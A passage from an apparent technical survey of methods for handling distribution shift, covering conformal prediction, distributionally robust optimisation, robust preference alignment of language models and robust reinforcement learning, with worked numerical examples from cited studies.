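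The pattern was the same on three real datasets with a coverage target of 80%. In one, a model trained on New York census data predicted whether people in South Dakota earned more than $50,000. In another, a model trained on 811 participants in a study of COVID-related headlines predicted how willing the 1,583 participants in a replication would be to share the headlines. The third used student records with partly simulated outcomes. Each time, the two simpler methods covered less than 80% of cases, the joint ball covered far more, and the combined method stayed near 80% over a wide range of radii.

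This improvement depends on how accurate the estimated likelihood ratios are. Ai and Ren bound the loss of coverage by a multiple of the average error in these ratios. For their simulated target and an answer radius of 0.01, an average error of 0.1 in ratios that average 1 can lower coverage by about six percentage points. A second version of the method also estimates how the scores depend on the inputs. Its loss of coverage depends on the product of the two estimation errors, plus a term for sampling, so a good estimate of either one can make up for a poor estimate of the other.

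The method also needs inputs from the new setting, so it cannot provide a guarantee before they are collected. An engineer who must decide before launch has to use the joint ball or guess the new mix of inputs. Every kind of new input must also have occurred in the old data. The radius must hold for practically every input, not just on average, so a large change in the answers for one small group would break the assumption. If some answers from the new setting are available, Ai and Ren suggest using them to estimate an upper limit on the radius. Otherwise, they suggest calculating sets for several radii and letting the user choose.

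### Planning around moving obstacles

A vehicle planning a route among other road users has to predict where they will be. Conformal prediction can put a disc around each predicted position, and the planner then looks for a route that avoids the discs. If the other road users start to behave differently, the discs may be too small.

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) build a planner that allows for this. They divide each prediction error by a typical size, and their score is the largest result over all times, look-ahead steps and obstacles. A single threshold on this score makes all the discs hold at once with a chosen probability, here 90%. They credit Zhao and co-authors (2024) with a version that uses an f-divergence ball around one fixed set of training data, and argue that such a ball can make the discs excessively large.

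So they reduce the shift before adding a safety margin. They train a diffusion model to generate synthetic scores for different traffic conditions. While driving, the vehicle measures the current condition (the average sideways speed of the obstacles) and generates scores to match. The radius then has to cover only the difference between synthetic and real scores.

The theory allows f-divergences, but the experiments use the Wasserstein distance of infinite order, which limits how far any score can move. This makes the margin easy to calculate, because the threshold rises by that limit.

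The simulation has a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. It was run in ten shifted environments, five of which supplied training data for the diffusion model. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, it collided often with discs from one fixed set of data and sometimes with synthetic scores that had no margin. Both versions with a margin had almost no collisions and kept 90% coverage in all ten environments. Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions, even when the discs were too small, so few collisions are not evidence that the coverage guarantee holds.

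Rahaman and colleagues set the margin in two ways. The first method estimates it from a small number of real trajectories in the new environment, which a vehicle may not have when conditions change. The second uses a bound on the error of the diffusion model. That bound limits a kind of average movement of the scores (the Wasserstein distance of order 2), whereas the margin requires a limit on the largest movement. The second method's good results are evidence that the margin was large enough in the simulation, but they don't prove that it always will be.

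Planning may also be too slow in practice. With 500 to 1,000 synthetic scores, it takes less than half a second per step on an ordinary processor, but the simulated vehicle moves in steps of an eighth of a second.

The guarantee also assumes that the planner finds a feasible route at every step and that the vehicle's actions do not affect how the others behave. Real drivers brake or swerve when a car changes lanes, so the vehicle's plan can cause a shift that its discs do not allow for. Rahaman and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

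## Training a model against the worst case in the set

An engineer who can retrain a model can also reduce its worst-case expected loss. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does this by choosing the parameters that minimise that loss instead of the average loss.

### The training loop

Each round of training calculates the loss of every training example under the current parameters, then finds the weights in the ball that maximize the weighted average loss. It then holds those weights fixed and changes the parameters slightly to lower that average.

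The direction comes from the gradient of the worst-case loss:

gradient of the worst case = Σ q · (gradient of the loss on each example)

where q is an example's probability under the worst-case distribution. The formula has no term for the change in q, because the weights already maximise the weighted loss and a small change in them has no first-order effect. Duchi and Namkoong find the weights with a fast bisection search and use this loop on datasets of up to about 100,000 examples.

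The divergence determines which examples contribute most to the gradient. The table uses the transcriber from earlier in this report, whose loss is 0 on 90% of recordings, 1 on 9% and 10 on 1%.

| Set | Weight on a loss of 0 | Weight on a loss of 1 | Weight on a loss of 10 | Share of the total loss from losses of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 53% |
| Chi-squared, 0.2 | 0.92 | 1.35 | 5.27 | 81% |
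| KL, 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 7.96 | 89% |
| Ratio cap, 5 | 0.56 | 5 | 5 | 53% |

If no two losses are equal, training with a cap of 5 uses only the fifth of the data with the highest losses in each round.

### What goes wrong with small batches

Large models train on small random batches because calculating every loss before every step would take too long. The gradient from a batch is correct on average in ordinary training but biased in robust training, because the worst case within a batch is usually milder than the worst case over all the data.

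Suppose a classifier fails on 10% of the training data and the ratio cap is 10, so the true worst-case error rate is 100%. In a batch of 10, the worst-case rate is 100% if the batch contains a failure and 0% otherwise, so the average over batches is 65%. The average rises to 88% for batches of 100 and 96% for batches of 1,000.

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) prove in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the average over batches never exceeds the true worst case. This is because the dual formula takes a minimum over λ and η, and the average of the minima found separately for each batch is at most the minimum for all the data. For the ratio cap and the chi-squared ball, the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n in the batch size n, apart from a logarithmic factor for chi-squared. For a chi-squared penalty without a hard radius, it shrinks as 1/n.

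Levy and colleagues do not analyse an ordinary KL ball, where the bias from small batches can be extreme for rare failures. With a radius of 0.1 nats, a failure that occurs once in a million examples has a worst-case rate of 1.19%. Only about one in 10,000 batches of 100 examples contains such a failure, and the worst-case rate within that batch is 8.05%. The average over batches is therefore 0.0008%, about 1,500 times too low, so training on small batches gives rare failures far less weight than the full KL ball would.

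With a hard chi-squared radius, the gradient can also vary greatly from batch to batch. Suppose two equally common kinds of example have almost the same loss and a rare third kind has a much higher one. At a radius of 0.2, whichever common kind has the slightly higher loss gets 72% of the weight in a batch without the rare kind. In a batch of 100 with one rare example, each common kind gets about 47%. Levy and colleagues prove that for every batch size there are problems where the variance of the gradient does not fall below a level set by the radius. A penalty avoids this because a tiny difference in loss then changes the weights only slightly.

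Even so, small batches make robust training affordable. To get within ε of the lowest possible worst case under a ratio cap c, their method needs about c/ε² gradient evaluations, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary training and N/ε² for a method that uses all N examples at every step. With a cap of 10 and a million examples, robust training takes about ten times as many evaluations as ordinary training, instead of a million times as many. For a chi-squared ball the number is about ρ/ε³. (These figures leave out constants and logarithms, and the proofs require a convex loss, which rules out deep networks.)

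In experiments with linear models on digits and ImageNet, the small-batch methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than the full-batch method. The bias was negligible even with batches of 10. Levy and colleagues also tested an estimator that occasionally draws a much larger batch to correct the bias, but its extra variance made it perform worse than a well-tuned small batch.

### When robust training changes the model

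Robust training makes a difference when no single model suits everyone. Duchi and Namkoong illustrate this by estimating one number for several hidden groups. If 90% of the data centre on 0 and 10% on 1, ordinary training with squared error gives 0.1. As the ratio cap rises, the robust estimate approaches 0.5, which has the lowest loss on the worse-off group. The method doesn't need group labels to do this. But if one linear model is correct for everyone and the noise is symmetric with a single peak, robust and ordinary training have the same ideal solution.

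In their first simulation, they trained linear classifiers on 100 examples with five features, where 10% of the labels were wrong, and tested them on 100,000 examples whose true classification boundary had been rotated by up to 180 degrees. Without rotation, the ordinarily trained model had the lowest average loss, and the most conservative robust model (Cressie-Read order 1.5) had the highest. At large rotations, this ranking reversed.

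The chi-squared ball in this simulation contains rotations of only up to about 25 degrees, so much of the improvement came at larger rotations, which the guarantee does not cover. The improvement may also reflect less confident scores more than higher accuracy. The simulation used the hinge loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and a classifier that gives every input a score of zero has a loss of 1 at any rotation. A model with less confident scores can therefore have a lower loss after a large rotation without labelling more inputs correctly.

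In the second simulation, a linear relationship changed for the 5% of examples with the highest values of one feature. With 2,000 training examples, a larger radius reduced the high losses and slightly increased the average loss.

In an experiment on real images, Duchi and Namkoong replaced between 0% and 10% of 60,000 handwritten training digits with typewritten ones and trained a linear classifier on features from a small neural network. The table shows the percentage of typewritten test digits that each model misclassified. The robust model's chi-squared radius is 100.

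| Typewritten share of training data | All digits, ordinary | All digits, robust | Digit 9, ordinary | Digit 9, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35 | 16.78 | 30.12 | 25.98 |
| 0.1% | 12.14 | 10.40 | 21.95 | 17.03 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 | 10.73 | 5.81 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.59 |

Robust training reduced accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, and the error stayed below 1%. This loss was small compared with the improvement on typewritten digits. However, with no typewritten training data, the error on the digit 6 rose from 35.6% to 38.4%.

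More varied data helped far more than robust training did. Adding six typewritten images of each digit reduced the ordinary model's error from 17.35% to 12.14%, while robust training without them reduced it only to 16.78%. No chi-squared ball of finite radius contains the typewritten digits if none appear in the training data.

Duchi and Namkoong also trained classifiers to recognise 120 breeds of dog from 12,000 photographs, and counted an answer as correct if the right breed was among the five highest-scoring. Accuracy on the hardest breed rose from 3% to 17%. Overall accuracy also rose, from 28% to 38%, although robust training is expected to lower average performance. They suspect that the method acted partly as regularisation, so this experiment is weak evidence of robustness to a shift. The results of a test on crime rates in 2,118 communities were closer to the expected trade-off.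 Compared with standard regularised regression, the robust method had a similar or slightly higher median error and a much smaller maximum error.

### Why wider protection takes more data

The same researchers prove that learning is slower when the ball allows heavier reweighting. Apart from logarithmic factors, the gap between the trained model's worst-case loss and the lowest possible one shrinks at the same rate as the error in estimating a worst-case loss. This rate is slower than 1/√n for Cressie-Read orders between 1 and 2, and they prove that no training method can improve on it in the least favourable case.

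Training data can miss rare failures that are much more likely under the worst-case distribution. A failure with probability 1/n has about a 37% chance of being absent from n examples. As n grows, its worst-case probability falls as 1/√n for a chi-squared ball but much more slowly for a KL ball, so extra data help less under KL. These rates describe the hardest problems. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the trained parameters eventually converge at the usual rate of 1/√n.

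### Does it make classifiers robust?

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) argues that the approach can fail to achieve its purpose in classification. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the two-outcome equation applies, and the worst-case error rate rises with the ordinary error rate until it reaches 100%. Below that point, choosing the trained classifier with the lowest worst-case error rate therefore gives the same result as choosing the one with the lowest ordinary error rate.

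Suppose classifier A is wrong on 5% of every kind of recording. Classifier B is wrong on all recordings with unfamiliar accents, which make up 2% of the total, and on 3.06% of the rest, so its overall error rate is also 5%. Over a KL ball of radius 0.165 nats, both have a worst-case error rate of 21.6%. But in the new region, where 12% of recordings have unfamiliar accents, A is still wrong on 5% and B on 14.7%. The worst cases are equal because, for each classifier, the ball contains a distribution that puts more weight on that classifier's mistakes, whatever kind of recording they occur on.

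Training normally uses a smoother loss, such as the logistic loss, because the error rate is hard to minimise directly. Hu and colleagues prove that using a smoother loss does not fully remove the problem. Robust training still has a solution that gives the best classifier for the training distribution if data is unlimited and the model is completely flexible. With limited data and a model that outputs a single score, any solution of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily.

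A steeper loss can still lead to a different and more useful classifier when the model is too simple to fit every group. The lower error rates on typewritten digits are an example. But Hu and colleagues are right that the theory doesn't guarantee this, because bounding the logistic loss over a ball may not usefully bound the number of wrong labels. They address this by restricting the set to shifts with a known structure. For instance, if only the mix of recording kinds can change, the worst case of classifier B becomes higher than that of classifier A.

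### Mislabelled examples

A steeper loss also makes training more sensitive to errors in the data. If the transcriber's losses of 10 come from wrong reference transcripts instead of its own serious mistakes, then 89% of the total loss under the KL weights in the table comes from bad data.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found this problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 examples and measured its accuracy overall and on the worst of four demographic groups. Robust training with either the ratio cap or chi-squared gave lower accuracy than ordinary training, and the accuracy fluctuated during training. They then removed the 1,000 examples that an ordinary model fitted worst, 200 at a time, and robust training became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training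 became only slightly worse, but robust training became much worse again.

The flipped labels are stronger evidence than the removed data. Removing a fifth of the data because it is hard to fit also removes people who are unusual but correctly labelled, so the first result does not show that bad labels caused the original trouble. The chi-squared radius may also have contributed. For a smallest group that makes up a tenth of the data, Zhai and colleagues' formula gives a radius of 81, although 9 is enough to contain that group. The oversized radius cannot be the whole explanation, because the ratio cap had the same problem without one.

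The proposed remedy, DORO, discards a chosen share of the highest losses in each batch and calculates the worst case over the rest. For the transcriber, discarding 1% removes the losses of 10 and lowers the KL worst case from 0.90 to 0.24. The lower figure is a better guide for training if those losses came from wrong reference transcripts, but if they came from recordings whose meaning the transcriber reversed, DORO has discarded the mistakes that matter most. An engineer can't tell which is the case from the losses alone, and has to inspect some of the discarded examples.

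Zhai and colleagues report that DORO improved accuracy and stability on COMPAS, photographs of celebrities and online comments. But *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues that the algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. It also argues that DORO's theoretical guarantees can be weaker than those of standard outlier-resistant methods when there is little or no distribution shift.

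More recent results, such as the gains from KL training in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, are more favourable to robust training, but they do not settle how well it handles natural shifts. In *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, Mandal (2026) studied rules for deciding who should receive a treatment or a place on a programme. He trained them with KL, chi-squared and ratio-cap sets on data modelled on a Californian welfare-to-work programme, using different counties for training and testing. Robust rules did better than ordinary ones under this shift and remained competitive without it. However, the data were partly synthetic, and Mandal chose the shift himself.

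The distributions in Mandal's ball differ in who is in the population but not in how much each kind of person benefits. A completely flexible rule would treat exactly the people who benefit, whatever the mix, so robust training could not improve on it. Robust training can help only when the rule has to be simple or the estimated benefits are uncertain. Mandal proves that the robust rule can be learned at a rate faster than 1/√n if few people have a benefit close to zero, because errors about the others rarely change the decision.

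### Language models and changing preferences

Developers often adjust a language model by asking people which of two answers they prefer and training the model to produce similar answers. The people who later use the model may have different preferences. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) train against the worst case in a ball around the distribution of prompts and preferences.

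The KL penalty in standard preference training keeps the model's answers close to those of an earlier version, whereas a KL ball around the data limits how far the users and their preferences can move.

Sahu and Wells start from REBEL, a method in which the model produces two answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The update adjusts the relative probabilities of the answers to match the difference between their scores, and the loss is the squared error in this match. In the robust version, a KL ball gives more weight to pairs with large errors, a chi-squared ball requires a search over one multiplier, and a Wasserstein ball adds a penalty on the gradient of the loss.

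Earlier theory for KL and Wasserstein sets bounded the squared parameter error by a multiple of √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of comparisons. Sahu and Wells prove a bound proportional to d/n, which is the rate of ordinary preference training under favourable conditions. With 100 parameters and 10,000 comparisons, the bound falls from 0.1 to 0.01, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the data cover the relevant answers, so the result does not apply directly to a full language model.

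They report better results than earlier robust and non-robust methods on three benchmarks, including mixtures of preferences that did not appear in training. An f-divergence ball can contain a shift to a new mixture of known preferences. But the weights raise the earlier problem of outliers, since a pair can have a large error only because the reward model scored it badly.

### Planning with uncertain transitions

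In reinforcement learning, each action brings a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. Developers often train such systems in a simulator whose probabilities differ from those in the real world, so robust methods put a separate ball around the probabilities for each state and action:

value of an action = reward + γ · (lowest expected value of the next state over the ball)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, about 100 steps matter.

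Wang and colleagues compile bounds on how many simulated transitions are needed to learn a nearly optimal plan. The table shows these bounds for γ = 0.99 as multiples of the requirement for ordinary reinforcement learning, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Where the lower and upper bounds differ, it gives both.

| Set | Rarest transition has probability 0.001 | Rarest transition has probability one in a million |
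|---|---|---|
| Total variation, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared, 0.2 | 21 to 46 | 21 to 46 |
| KL, 0.1 | 11 to 350 | 100 to 320,000 |

Total variation requires the fewest samples, and learning a robust plan with it takes fewer than learning an ordinary one. Under its worst case, the system has some chance of moving to the least valuable state at every step, which limits how much the values of different states can differ and makes them easier to estimate. For KL, the number of samples needed depends on the probability of the rarest transition, but the true number is uncertain because the gap between the upper and lower bounds is wide.

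This ranking assumes that the simulator can start from any state. A system that learns only from its own experience has to reach a state before it can learn what to do there. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, point out that under total variation, a state the system rarely visits in training can become critical in the worst case. They argue that chi-squared and KL sets do not have this problem.

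A calculation for a single step supports them on chi-squared but not on KL. Suppose the system reaches a state with probability p in training and q in the worst case. An error in that state affects the worst-case value in proportion to q, so keeping the effect below ε takes a number of visits proportional to q²/ε². Each visit takes about 1/p attempts, so the total number of attempts is proportional to q²/(pε²). The ratio q/√p also appears in the proof of Ghosh and colleagues' lower bound.

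| Set | q²/p for a state with p = 1% | q²/p for a state with p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| KL, 0.1 | 0.65 | 140 |
| Total variation, 0.1 | 1.2 | 10,000 |

Under chi-squared, rare states do not take more attempts to learn, because the limit on how much a state's probability can grow in the worst case offsets the difficulty of reaching it. Under KL, the number of attempts does increase as a state becomes rarer, though more slowly than under total variation. Total variation therefore requires the most data without a simulator, even though it requires the least with one.

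Ghosh and colleagues' own bounds show the same difference between chi-squared and KL. For chi-squared, the number of samples their algorithm needs matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors and does not depend on the probability of the rarest transition. For KL, the upper bound is inversely proportional to that probability and contains a factor of e^(2H²), where H is the number of steps in an episode. With ten steps, this factor is about 10⁸⁷. The lower bound has no such exponential, so the factor may come from the method of proof.

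In practice, the KL algorithm worked with episodes of 40 and 80 steps in Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. In that game and in a betting problem, both the KL and chi-squared versions learned good robust plans from fewer episodes than an ordinary algorithm and an earlier robust one. The tests scored each plan by its worst case over the same kind of ball used in robust training, so they did not measure how the plans would perform if the ice became slippery in some other way.
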